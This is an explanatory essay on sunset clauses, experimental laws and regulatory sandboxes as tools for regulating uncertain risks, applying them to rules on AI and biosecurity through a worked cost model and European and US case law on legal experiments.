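# Temporary laws, experimental laws and regulatory sandboxes for uncertain technology risks

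## What temporary laws, experimental laws and regulatory sandboxes are

Temporary laws, experimental laws and regulatory sandboxes are legal devices for making rules under uncertainty. A temporary law is a law or regulation that ends on a set date unless someone extends it. An experimental law is a temporary rule that applies to a limited group or area so that lawmakers can evaluate its effects before they write a general rule. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a firm while it tests a new product for a limited time, under a plan they have both agreed to. Governments have used these devices for speed limits, cannabis, state agencies and money transfers, and the EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes for AI systems.

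Legislators often have to choose before anyone knows the size of a risk, and all of these tools respond to that problem. Doing nothing may let the harm happen, but an ordinary statute stays in force until someone gathers the votes to repeal it, even if the guess behind it turns out to be wrong. With an expiry date, the people who want to keep the rule have to gather the votes instead. However, people find it hard to plan around a law that may expire. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary if law is to keep up with society, and that it may bring more certainty in the long run.

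### The instruments

A sunset clause sets the date or condition on which a rule expires. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002), a history written for the US Congress, describes an early example in the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Under the Act, each advisory committee ends after two years unless a statute gives it a different lifespan or someone formally renews it for two more. A review clause also sets a date, but only for re-examining the rule. The rule stays in force whatever the review finds, so it continues if nobody acts, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires. Georgia, Indiana and Kansas ended up with arrangements like a review clause. McMurtry lists them as states where the evaluation of agencies continued after automatic termination had ended.

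Experimental laws differ from other temporary laws in that they apply to a limited group and must be evaluated. Ranchordás's *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* defines an experimental regulation as one that departs from existing law for a period fixed beforehand, covers a limited group or territory that the regulator picks on objective criteria, and ends in an evaluation, though there may also be periodic evaluations along the way. The Swiss government, for example, tried out a temporary speed limit of 50 km/h in urban areas. *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law* (Flückiger, 2024) reports that in 1982 the Federal Supreme Court accepted that the power to set general speed limits includes the power to try one locally first.

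An experimentation clause is a provision that lets an authority depart from existing law for a trial. Since 2021, such a clause in Swiss narcotics law has allowed the Federal Office of Public Health to authorise scientific pilot trials of drugs with cannabis-like effects, within strict limits of scope and duration. The clause itself expires after ten years.

A waiver, which is narrower still, is permission to disregard a named legal requirement for a limited time. The part of the UK's financial services statute headed *Rules and Guidance* (2023) lets either of the country's two financial regulators waive or modify some of its own rules, but no others, for a particular firm that has asked or consents.

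A sandbox may use waivers, but the regulator supervises the firms that receive them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the first year, which had two six-month test periods. Each firm had a case officer and a plan for ending the test at any point with minimal harm to customers, and had to write a final report. The FCA received 146 applications for the two periods and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa using a digital currency and completed every transfer in under an hour. In many tests of this kind, the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

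### What ends, who must act, and what anyone measures

Much of the confusion about these instruments clears up if one asks what ends under each, who has to act for it to continue, and whether anyone measures the results.

| Instrument | What ends | Who must act for it to continue | What anyone measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Nothing | Nobody; opponents must repeal it | Nothing, unless another duty requires it |
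| Sunset clause | The rule | Whoever has the power to renew it, usually the legislature | Often the rule's record, though the clause works without a review |
| Review clause | Nothing | Nobody | The rule's record |
| Experimental law | The rule under trial | The lawmaker, who must renew it or turn it into a general rule | The rule's effects, ideally against a control group |
| Experimentation clause | Each trial; the clause too, if it has its own expiry date | The authority, trial by trial | Whatever the clause requires |
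| Waiver | One firm's exemption | The firm and the regulator | Nothing by default |
| Regulatory sandbox | One firm's test | The firm, which must qualify under the ordinary rules or stop | The product and the firm, and sometimes the rule |

The last column separates sunset laws from experiments. Flückiger points out that sunset legislation was meant to curb the growth of regulation, so it is not experimental by intention, although a rule that runs for some years and is then assessed has had a test of sorts. Stricter scholars call a law "experimental" only if it has a control group of people who live under the old rule while others live under the new one. Without one, an evaluator can report what happened during the trial but will struggle to show that the rule caused it.

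A regulatory sandbox puts a time limit on a firm's test, but the law it is attached to is usually not temporary, even if the sandbox can make it look provisional. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page states that a firm must have authorisation or registration before it carries out any regulated activity. New entrants receive a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test. The FCA may waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is overly difficult for the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. It can also write a letter promising no disciplinary action, which lasts only as long as the test and does not affect customers' claims against the firm. When the test ends, the firm obtains full authorisation or leaves the market, and the law remains as it was before the test.

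The FCA's assessment of its sandbox's first year fits this reading. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. Most of those with a restricted authorisation later got a full one. Every indicator of success in the FCA's overview of the year concerned firms or their tests, not rules that the FCA had changed or dropped. This was reasonable because the sandbox's purpose was to promote competition, but it means that a sandbox can meet its goals without showing whether the surrounding rules work well.

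Some sandboxes test the rule itself. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes schemes that start with an innovator facing a legal barrier from schemes that a regulator starts to test, for example, simpler requirements against the current ones. The second kind is close to experimental law, but the OECD treats the innovator's request as the standard case. EU governments hoped sandboxes would do more: the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on Regulatory Sandboxes and Experimentation Clauses* (2020) presented them as a way for regulators to learn from real-world evidence how best to regulate innovations, and noted that experimentation clauses are often their legal basis. But what a regulator learns in a sandbox changes the law only if someone with the power to amend it does so, and there is no deadline for that decision.

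### Where the instruments came from

Sunset laws began as a way to limit how long government agencies last. William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, told President Roosevelt that every agency should be abolished within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated captured it. According to Douglas, Roosevelt was delighted by the suggestion but never acted on it. In the 1970s the Colorado chapter of the campaign group Common Cause took up the idea, and Craig Barnes, a Denver lawyer, came up with the name. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. *Sunset Laws*, an article of the time, reported that the law required each agency to prove at a public hearing that the public still needed it.

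The idea spread fast, and by 1982, McMurtry records, 36 states had some version of it. In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have made Congress review most federal programmes at least once every ten years, but the bill never became law. By 1990 twelve of the 36 states had stopped using sunset review, for reasons that included its cost, heavy lobbying and the small number of agencies it closed.

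European lawyers came to experimental law differently, through admiration for the natural sciences. Flückiger traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in the 1820s advised legislators to apply a law on trial and observe its effects. Austria had already introduced a civil code in Western Galicia with the stated intention of extending it to the whole country if it worked. In 1908 the French jurist Jean Cruet called for someone to do for legislation what the physiologist Claude Bernard had done for medicine. Lawmakers later adopted experimental laws piecemeal, including the Swiss speed limit and a 1999 EU directive that let member states try a reduced rate of VAT on labour-intensive services.

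When the FCA published its plan for a sandbox in November 2015, two older traditions already existed, one concerned with getting rid of rules and the other with learning from them. *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation*, a comparative study Ranchordás published in 2014, treats both as temporary legislation and proposes a legal framework for their use. In her later work on the sharing economy, Ranchordás argues that the result of an evaluation should not bind the regulator, but that a regulator who departs from it should have a heavier duty to give reasons.

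Writing about services such as Uber in *The Innovation State*, Ranchordás (2015) recommended experiments when it is unclear which rule is best, but expressly not when the uncertainty is about risks to public health or safety. For technologies that may bring such risks, she leaned towards the sunrise clause, under which a rule takes effect only at a later date and once certain conditions are met. Developers then know the safety requirements in advance.

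### Rules on AI and biology

An AI-bio rule aims to reduce the risk that AI helps someone cause biological harm, which puts it beyond that limit. The best-known early proposal came from Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*. They wanted governments to require safety evaluations before the release of some biological AI models, which developers train mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biology. The requirement would cover a narrow class: models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations on very large amounts of such data, and smaller ones trained on especially sensitive data, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity to spread. They also wanted to make gene synthesis screening a legal duty, which no country did at the time. This means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the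 customers placing them, for signs of danger. They conceded that the models of 2024 might not be able to contribute much to a new pandemic pathogen, but they expected this to change, so they wanted regulators to have some freedom to redraw the class. A few months earlier, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, had argued against hurrying. In 2023 experts had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy. By early 2024 the research organisation RAND had found that current language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, and OpenAI had found that GPT-4 gave at most mild help. The ITIF saw this as a lesson about legislating in response to alarm. The two papers disagree less directly than they seem to, since the ITIF was writing about chatbots and Bloomfield's group mostly about specialised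 biological models.

Evidence from chatbots has since pointed the other way. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic specified that reaching the lower threshold meant the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, drew attention to how much this judgment depends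 on labour-intensive evaluations. Developers have introduced safeguards without waiting for legislation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Fable 5, a general-use model, with almost all biology queries blocked. Yet it remains hard to measure how much a model's answers help someone produce a working pathogen, and a randomised trial with novices in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

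## Deciding whether a rule should be temporary

Between 2023 and 2026, the evidence on whether AI helps people build biological weapons was first alarming, then reassuring, then more alarming again. Legislators who acted during that period had to guess what later evidence would show. An expiry date lets them revisit that guess. The legal scholar Gersen makes the fullest argument for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argues that because passing legislation takes so much effort, changing what happens when a legislature doesn't act affects both what legislators learn and who holds power.

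### The case for deciding twice

The idea is old. Alexander Hamilton defended the clause of the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time by arguing that Congress would have to debate the need for an army again and vote on it in public. Gersen calls his modern version staged decision-making. Legislators decide once with the little they know, and again at expiry, when they know at least as much and probably more. If the right policy depends on facts, the second decision is more likely to be correct. Venture capitalists similarly release money in rounds so that they can abandon a project between rounds. Gersen does not claim that this always helps. If the first decision was probably right, a second vote takes effort and gives opponents an opening for little gain.

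He also argues that people tend to overestimate risks that are new, vivid or catastrophic, and that frightened voters want immediate action. Politicians who cannot resist that pressure can at least give the law an expiry date. This delays a long-term commitment until the fear has had time to fade, even though it doesn't make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011), the main reply to Gersen, points out that the same psychology can produce too little regulation. People play down evidence against what they already believe, tolerate risks they have grown used to, and give more weight to immediate losses than to later ones. The decades it took to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes fit this pattern better than they fit panic. If underreaction is the more likely mistake, an expiry date could remove a rule that was already too weak. The psychology is therefore a reason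 to review a rule, but it does not settle whether the rule should lapse or continue if legislators fail to review it.

Temporary laws should also make lobbyists, who often know more than legislators, more honest, because an industry that misleads Congress when a law is passed must face it again when the law comes up for renewal. Gersen checked this prediction against the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which committed the US government to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years, and found that it fit poorly. Industry witnesses told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, yet insurers had supported bills in three earlier Congresses for similar federal help with natural disasters. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment for one portion of the theory". The case fits the rest of the theory better, because nobody in 2002 could estimate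 the chance of another attack, and after three years legislators would at least know the full cost of the last one.

An expiry date also moves power between legislatures. Today's majority chooses when a later one must take up the subject. One study that Gersen cites found that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs in Congress. In exchange, today's majority gives up some protection for its policy, since its successors can rewrite the law at renewal or let it lapse. The legislature as a whole gains power over agencies, which cannot stray far from its wishes if they need its vote to continue. Fagan explains in *Law and the Limits of Government* that legislatures also use expiry dates for less respectable reasons, to soften public opposition and to push political costs onto their successors.

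Softening opposition can be useful, though. Underhill and Ayres (2022) suggest that sunset clauses affect whether lawmakers reach the compromises they need to pass a law. If so, the realistic alternative to a temporary rule may be no rule, which makes some of the objections to expiry dates much weaker.

### What an expiry date costs

Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, partly because legislators can correct a lasting law whenever they like. In 1993 Congress passed a statutory ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the country, and in 2008 it removed the ban in line with a new scientific consensus. But as this example shows, correction can take fifteen years.

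Kysar's stronger points concern how temporary laws affect the people subject to them. In its annual report for 2007, General Electric warned investors that a valuable tax provision was about to expire. The provision had been about to expire four times before and was extended each time. She also cites work linking temporary subsidies to underinvestment in alternative energy. Ginsburg et al., whose case study is a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, list duplicate switching costs as a drawback of temporary law, because people pay to adapt to the rule and may have to pay again to change back.

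For a safety rule, the worst of these drawbacks is weak compliance. A developer that expects a testing duty to end in three years has little reason to build a permanent testing team. Gersen concedes this and notes that it also distorts the evidence about whether the rule works. If firms comply half-heartedly because the rule is temporary, it will look less useful than a permanent rule would have been, so legislators may drop it. Temporary benefits distort the evidence in the opposite direction. People rush to claim a tax break before it ends, which makes it look more effective than it is. Gersen concludes that legislators learn more from temporary laws when the missing information comes from outside sources, such as scientific research, than when it has to come from the behaviour of the people under the rule.

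Each renewal also attracts lobbying. Kysar argues that legislators can extract more from interest groups by threatening to let a law expire than by threatening to repeal it, because expiry requires no votes. When asked why certain tax breaks were not made permanent, one member of Congress she quotes answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Lobbyists gain too, since annual renewals keep their clients paying. Renewals must compete for time with a legislature's other work. In one of Kysar's hypothetical cases, a terrorist attack occupies Congress during the months when it had planned to extend an expiring law. The law could then end even though a majority wanted to keep it.

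How much of this applies to rules about risk is disputable. Most of Kysar's evidence comes from tax law, where legislators often add an expiry date only to make a tax cut look cheaper in official estimates. Fagan and Faure (2011) accept her argument for tax law in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* but argue that she applies it too broadly. Kysar herself would relax the presumption for emergencies and experiments. Empirical research has done little to settle the matter. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) surveyed the field in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* and found plenty of theory but very few empirical studies.

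### When a temporary rule pays

The arguments on both sides suggest three conditions for making a rule temporary. The uncertainty must matter to the decision, it must be possible to reduce it before the rule expires, and the harm must be tolerable if the rule lapses when it should have been kept.

Uncertainty about a risk is a reason to make a rule temporary only if some plausible finding would change whether the rule is worth keeping. Suppose a record-keeping duty costs almost nothing and would be worth having even on the lowest estimate of the risk. More research would not affect whether to keep the duty, and an expiry date would only create a chance of losing it.

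Whether uncertainty can shrink before a temporary rule expires depends on where the evidence comes from. Waiting for rare disasters produces evidence slowly. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a serious threat is 30%, and a serious threat would cause a visible incident in 5% of years, three years without an incident would lower the estimate only to about 27%. Laboratory trials and tests of what models can do may provide more evidence in the same period. But results from one year's models may be a poor guide to the next year's, so part of the uncertainty returns with each release. An expiry date suits a specific question, such as whether a certain kind of model gives a novice real help in the laboratory, provided that someone is running the study. It is much less suitable for a general worry about future AI.

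Letting a rule expire by mistake is tolerable if legislators can restore it before much harm is done, or if its effects outlast it. In *After the sunset*, Fagan (2013) analyses how temporary laws can keep influencing behaviour after they expire. A firm that built a testing team to comply with a rule may well keep the team after the rule expires, at least for a while.

Legislators can also wait until they know more, as Ranchordás advises for products such as social robots and driverless cars. But Fagan and Khan find, in an economic model of crisis preparation, that a government that acts too early or too late can discourage citizens from taking their own precautions. If the threat turns out to be real, waiting also leaves people as exposed as letting a needed law lapse would.

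### A worked example

A hypothetical rule requires developers of biological AI models above a set capability level to test them for misuse and restrict access to them. All figures here are invented, and the costs and harms could be in millions of dollars. The rule costs 50 a year. The threat has a 0.3 probability of being real. If it is real, the rule prevents 200 of harm a year; if not, it prevents nothing. At the end of the first term, there is a 0.6 probability that evidence settles whether the threat is real.

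A temporary rule and a permanent one are the same during the first term, so we only need to compare the ten years after it. If the threat is real, keeping the rule is worth 150 a year, or 1,500 over the decade. If not, keeping it wastes 500 over the decade. The expected value of a permanent rule over those ten years is therefore 0.3 × 1,500 − 0.7 × 500 = 100.

Suppose the rule expires and legislators follow the evidence. When the evidence settles the question, they keep the rule only if the threat is real, which is worth 0.3 × 1,500 = 450 on average. When it does not, they keep the rule because its expected value is still 100. The temporary rule is therefore worth 0.6 × 450 + 0.4 × 100 = 310, more than three times as much as the permanent one.

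That assumes the legislature always acts on evidence. A real legislature may renew a rule whatever the evidence says, which gives the same 100 as a permanent rule, or run out of time and let it lapse, which gives nothing.

| What happens at expiry | Value over ten years | Probability in case A | Probability in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators renew regardless of the evidence | 100 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
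| The rule lapses by accident | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Legislators decide on the evidence | 310 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Expected value of the temporary rule** | | **101** | **91** |

In case A, the temporary rule beats the permanent one by 1, and in case B it loses by 9. The general condition is short. Let *P* be the value of the permanent rule, *E* the value of a decision on the evidence, *d* the probability that legislators make such a decision, and *a* the probability of an accidental lapse. Automatic renewal then has a probability of 1 − *d* − *a*, and the temporary rule is worth

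(1 − *d* − *a*) × *P* + *d* × *E*.

This is greater than *P* whenever

***d* × (*E* − *P*) > *a* × *P*.**

The left side is the expected gain from deciding on the evidence, and the right side is the expected loss from accidents. With these figures, *E* − *P* is 210 and *P* is 100, so *d* must be at least 0.48 times *a*. The ratio of *d* to *a* is 0.5 in case A, which just passes, and 0.33 in case B, which fails.

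Automatic renewal does not appear in the condition because a temporary rule that legislators always renew is worth exactly as much as a permanent one. Renewing by habit wastes the benefit of the expiry date but does no further damage. Accidental lapses can make the temporary rule worse than a permanent one. Even so, in case A, deciding on the evidence more often adds more value than preventing lapses. Shifting 0.1 of probability from automatic renewal to decisions on the evidence adds 21, while shifting 0.1 from accidental lapse to automatic renewal adds 10.

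The margins are small, and the calculation leaves out the costs Kysar describes. The advantage of 1 in case A is about what the rule costs in a week, so a little half-hearted compliance or extra lobbying would erase it. But some of the assumptions disadvantage the temporary rule. The calculation assumes that an accidental lapse lasts for all ten years. If legislators restored the rule after one year, the temporary rule in case B would be worth 118, more than the permanent rule. And if a permanent rule had no chance of passing, even a temporary rule worth 91 would be far better than no rule.

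### When the harm is catastrophic

A larger potential harm weakens the case for a temporary rule. If the rule prevents 2,000 of harm a year when the threat is real, instead of 200, and every other figure stays the same, the permanent rule is worth 5,500 and a decision on the evidence 5,710. The difference is still 210 because the expiry date's only benefit is that it can end an unneeded rule, which saves the rule's cost whatever the size of the catastrophe (0.6 × 0.7 × 500 = 210). But the loss from an accidental lapse grows from 100 to 5,500. The temporary rule is now the better choice only if a decision on the evidence is more than 26 times as likely as an accidental lapse. Even if legislators never renewed out of habit, the probability of an accidental lapse would have to be below about 3.7%.

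A defender of expiry dates could answer that the probability used in these figures is itself in dispute. If people overestimate catastrophic risks, as Gersen argues, the true probability of the threat might be 0.03 rather than 0.3. The permanent rule would then be worth 100 again, even with the larger harm, and the expiry date would look slightly better than in the original example because the rule would be more likely to prove useless. When outcomes are averaged, the result depends on the expected harm relative to the cost of the rule, not on the size of the worst case alone.

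Averages, however, are a poor guide to harm that nobody can undo. Restoring an insurance scheme after a year's gap repairs most of the damage, but restoring the hypothetical rule would not stop a pandemic that began during the gap or recall a dangerous model that a developer had published. Others could have copied the model, so a one-year gap could cause harm for many years. Wrongly letting a rule against catastrophic biological harm lapse would therefore do too much harm to accept, and an expiry date on the whole rule makes sense only if its drafters can make an accidental lapse very unlikely. Otherwise the safer course is to keep the duties to test and to restrict access in force under a review clause, and to put expiry dates on the parts that legislators could do without for a while, such as a reporting requirement.

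## Finding legal authority for an experiment

A legislature needs no special authority to give a law an expiry date. Experiments are legally harder because they temporarily apply different rules to people in similar positions. Suppose a health agency imposes stricter customer checks on half of a country's gene synthesis firms for two years, to test whether the checks catch more dangerous DNA orders. Firms in the stricter half will object that their competitors escape the cost, and that it is impossible to plan around rules that may soon change back. They will also question whether the agency has the power to vary a law that parliament wrote for everyone.

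Courts and scholars in several European countries used to doubt that such trials were constitutional. They now accept trials that have a clear mandate in a statute, according to *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021). A regulator can run a trial without an explicit mandate only if its existing powers let it implement the law in different ways, as was the case in the Swiss speed limit trial.

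### What three principles demand of a trial

Equal treatment means that a lawmaker may not treat comparable cases differently without an objective justification. Every experiment with a comparison group treats comparable cases differently, so it needs such a justification. According to Ranchordás, an experiment meets this requirement if its experimental character is clear, its terms are well defined, it could not work without the difference in treatment, and the difference is proportionate to the expected benefit. The French financial regulator has complained about an additional problem with sandboxes. They divide the market into established firms under the full rules, new firms that the supervisor has admitted to lighter treatment, and equally innovative firms that must compete under the full rules because the supervisor has not admitted them.

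Legal certainty means that people can find out which rules apply to them. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on legislation, has repeatedly worried that experiments undermine it. Ranchordás reports, however, that lawyers now generally consider a trial compatible with legal certainty if people can tell who is using the power to experiment and in what way, when and how the trial will end, how it will be evaluated, and what their own position is in the meantime. A gene synthesis firm, for example, would need to know, among other things, what happens to an order it accepts on the last day of the trial and ships a week later.

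Proportionality limits the burden that a trial may place on people in order to learn something. According to Flückiger, the Swiss government gives priority to trials with volunteers and wants participants to be able to return to the ordinary law at short notice. It also requires trials to be reversible, which matters a great deal for biological risk. An agency can withdraw an extra duty to check customers, but if a trial exempts firms from checks and one of them ships a dangerous sequence, ending the trial does not get the sequence back. Proportionality can also favour experiments. The Swiss Federal Court has held that when a law's effects are uncertain, the authorities sometimes have a duty to try a potentially effective measure if they keep the risk under control.

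### France, the Netherlands and Germany

France has put the power to experiment in its constitution. Its courts had previously accepted experiments case by case. In 1993 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, held that an experiment was compatible with equal treatment if the legislature precisely defined its nature and scope and the cases in which the authorities could run it. The legislature also had to set the conditions and procedures for evaluating the experiment, and after the evaluation the authorities would keep, modify, generalise or abandon the rule.

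A 2003 amendment to the French constitution gave experiments an explicit legal basis. Article 37-1 allows statutes and regulations to contain experimental provisions for a limited purpose and a limited time. Article 72 lets local authorities depart from the national rules that govern their powers, for a limited purpose and time, if a statute or regulation has provided for it. Local authorities may not do so where the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right are at stake.

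The national route has been far more popular. *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* (Ponce Solé, 2026) cites a review by the French Council of State, the government's legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court. The review found 269 experiments under Article 37-1 and four under Article 72 by June 2019. The Council also criticised the rules as rigid, and parliament amended them in 2021. Despite their constitutional basis, some of the experiments reviewed had contradictory aims or badly constructed samples, and the authorities had extended some to everyone before the evaluation was finished.

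The Netherlands authorises experiments through individual statutes, more than 50 of which contained an experimentation clause by 2018. Under points 2.41 and 2.42 of the national drafting guidelines, each clause should include details such as the experiment's purpose, its maximum duration and the rules the regulator may depart from. The last of these is important because a general permission to depart from "this Act" lets the regulator depart from any part of the statute, whereas a clause that names specific articles leaves parliament in control of the rest.

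Germany has also relied on clauses in individual statutes. Under Article 80 of its constitution, a statute that delegates the power to make regulations must specify the content, purpose and extent of that power, so a vague permission to experiment is risky. A typical clause, in the Passenger Transport Act, lets licensing authorities approve temporary exceptions to test new kinds of transport. The federal economics ministry has published guidance on drafting such clauses. In late 2024 the federal government approved a bill for a general sandbox act (the *Reallabore-Gesetz*), which was meant to set common standards for sandboxes. Permission to depart from a particular statute would still have had to come from a clause in that statute. Parliament did not pass the bill before the election of February 2025, so it lapsed.

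### Stepwise legislation in the EU

A leading EU case on applying a new rule to some industries before others is the European Court of Justice's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008). The EU's emissions trading directive required steelmakers to hold a permit and surrender allowances to cover their carbon dioxide emissions, but it left out the chemical industry and producers of non-ferrous metals such as aluminium. The steelmakers, whose products compete with plastics and aluminium, argued that this was unequal treatment.

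The judges agreed that the industries were comparable, because all greenhouse gas emissions contribute to the same danger, and that the directive put steel at a disadvantage. But they upheld the difference in treatment because a legislature setting up a complex new system may proceed step by step and learn from experience. The legislature must choose whom to include first by objective criteria, based on the technical and scientific information available at the time, and must be able to prove to the court that it did so. It must also review its choice at reasonable intervals.

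The EU institutions met this standard with fairly simple numbers. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, compared with about 10,000 in the entire scheme, so including it could have overwhelmed the administrators. The non-ferrous metals sector emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with steel's 174.8 million. The steelmakers pointed out that the scheme did include pulp and paper, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes. The European Court of Justice did not answer this directly, which suggests that it does not expect a legislature to draw the line perfectly.

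Arcelor helps anyone who wants to start an AI-bio rule with a few developers or firms. The EU could, for instance, begin with the largest gene synthesis companies if it had figures showing that they handle most orders. But the case concerned a lasting scheme that the EU meant to widen, not a trial that would end. Advocate General Maduro, who advised the court, considered differences in treatment inherent in any experiment, but the judges relied on the scheme's novelty and complexity. They also required the rule to be reviewed, which is a much weaker guarantee than an expiry date.

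### The US pilot that never ran

American agencies face a stricter test, at least when they lack a specific mandate. The test was established in a case about stock exchange fees. When an investor accepts an offer posted on a US stock exchange, the exchange usually charges a fee and pays most of it as a rebate to whoever posted the offer. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share. Critics argued that the rebates tempted brokers to send orders to the exchange that paid them best, even if the customer got a worse deal. Defenders replied that rebates encouraged traders to post better prices. An advisory committee voted 15 to 1 for an experiment, and in December 2018 the SEC adopted one, the Transaction Fee Pilot.

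The SEC would have picked 1,460 stocks at random. For half of them it would have lowered the cap to 0.1 cents, and for the other half it would have kept the old cap but banned rebates. All other stocks would have served as a control group. The pilot would have ended after one year unless the SEC extended it for a second, and the SEC would have collected data for six months before and after it. The restrictions would have applied only to exchanges, although about a third of trading took place elsewhere.

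The New York Stock Exchange and other exchanges sued, and the SEC put the restrictions on hold. In *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit struck down the pilot before it began. The SEC had relied on its general power to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Securities Exchange Act. The court held that this power did not cover a costly rule whose only purpose was to find out whether there was a problem. "Rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve," the majority wrote. The SEC had taken no side in the dispute over rebates and had no plan for what to do with the results. It had described the pilot as a shock to the market that would produce measurable reactions.

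The Act also forbids the SEC to burden competition unless the burden serves the Act's purposes. The SEC had argued that collecting the data was necessary, but not that the fee restrictions were necessary. This requirement is awkward for any agency that wants to experiment, because it has to justify the restrictions before it has the evidence the experiment would provide.

The majority did not rule out experiments in general. It distinguished an older case about a two-year trial of a telegram service, in which the regulator was testing a feasible solution to a problem it had identified. It also cited the exchanges' observation that an earlier SEC experiment, the Tick Size Pilot, had followed an order from Congress.

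In her concurrence to the D.C. Circuit's decision, Judge Pillard agreed with the result but thought the case much closer. She noted that Congress had ordered only a study of tick sizes (the minimum steps in which prices move), and that the SEC had then run the pilot under its own authority. In her view, the SEC plainly can run pilots. She thought it could even have treated the uncertainty about fees as the problem, if it had explained why that uncertainty was harmful enough to justify the burden. But she found that the SEC had not given a problem, a method for testing it, or the kinds of steps it might take if the data supported them. At the hearing, the SEC's lawyers could point to only three lines in a 104-page rule that came close to stating the problem.

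Pillard's version seems the better guide for drafters because it specifies what would have been enough. The agency in the gene synthesis example would be legally vulnerable if it announced that experts disagree about customer checks and that it wanted data. It would be much safer if it stated that it believed current checks let dangerous orders through, that stricter checks should catch at least a fifth more of the test orders its inspectors place, and that it would propose the stricter checks for all firms if they succeeded and drop them if they failed. If Congress expressly authorised the trial, the objection that defeated the SEC's pilot would largely disappear.

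Oddly, the SEC later imposed on the whole market a cap that it had tried and failed to test on 730 stocks for a year. In 2024 it lowered the cap to 0.1 cents for every stock priced at a dollar or more, with no end date. The exchanges sued again but lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). The judges held that an agency may rely on basic economic theory and has no general duty to commission its own studies.

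The cases did differ, because by 2024 the SEC had taken a position, had newer research, and was also reducing the minimum tick size, which everyone agreed required a lower fee cap. Still, the two rulings give an uncertain agency an incentive to sound more confident than it is and skip the experiment.

An agency can also err by deciding the outcome in advance. The French Council of State found that some experiments served only to support decisions the authorities had already taken, and the Swiss government forbids calling a measure experimental if its drafters know from the start that it is permanent. An agency therefore needs a definite hypothesis that it is willing to drop. Pillard thought this possible, since stating a testable hypothesis does not mean prejudging the result.

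### Assigning rules by lottery

The SEC's pilot was close to what the legal scholars Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin proposed in *Randomizing Law* (2011). They argued that governments should test laws as researchers test medicines, by randomly assigning people or firms to different rules, and that agencies should eventually do this routinely. If a regulator chooses who tries a new rule, or lets firms volunteer, those who try it may have differed from the rest before the test began. With random assignment the two groups differ only by chance, and Ranchordás, citing the three scholars, notes that these differences shrink as the groups grow.

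The obvious objection to setting legal requirements by lottery is that it is unfair. Two identical firms may face very different costs because of a random draw. People normally expect a government to give a reason for treating them worse than their neighbour, and being picked at random does not seem like one.

Defenders of randomization have a good reply to the objection that it treats similar people differently. If nobody knows which rule is better, nobody knows which group is worse off. Everyone has the same chance of being selected, and a lottery is harder to rig than an official's choice of participants. Governments already treat similar people differently when they phase in a rule by region or size, and they usually learn less from that than they would from randomizing.

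The reply is weaker when one group obviously bears the cost, as the firms with stricter checks would, and weaker still when the risk falls on outsiders. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who can consent to the risk, the people a released pathogen might infect are in neither group of firms and have not been asked. A fairer trial of biosecurity rules would keep minimum safeguards for all firms and randomize only the additional duties, or the date each firm must start to comply.

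Whether a lottery is lawful depends largely on the purpose written into the statute, since Arcelor requires criteria suited to the aim of the legislation. If the only stated aim is to reduce a danger, choosing firms at random looks arbitrary, because it ignores which of them are most dangerous. But random choice is about as suitable as any criterion could be when the statute also aims to find out whether a rule works. The American case does not rule out this argument, because the D.C. Circuit expressed no view on the exchanges' complaint that the pilot discriminated against companies whose stocks were assigned to the test groups. The court objected that the SEC had no authority to impose such burdens merely to learn.

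### What the enabling provision must state

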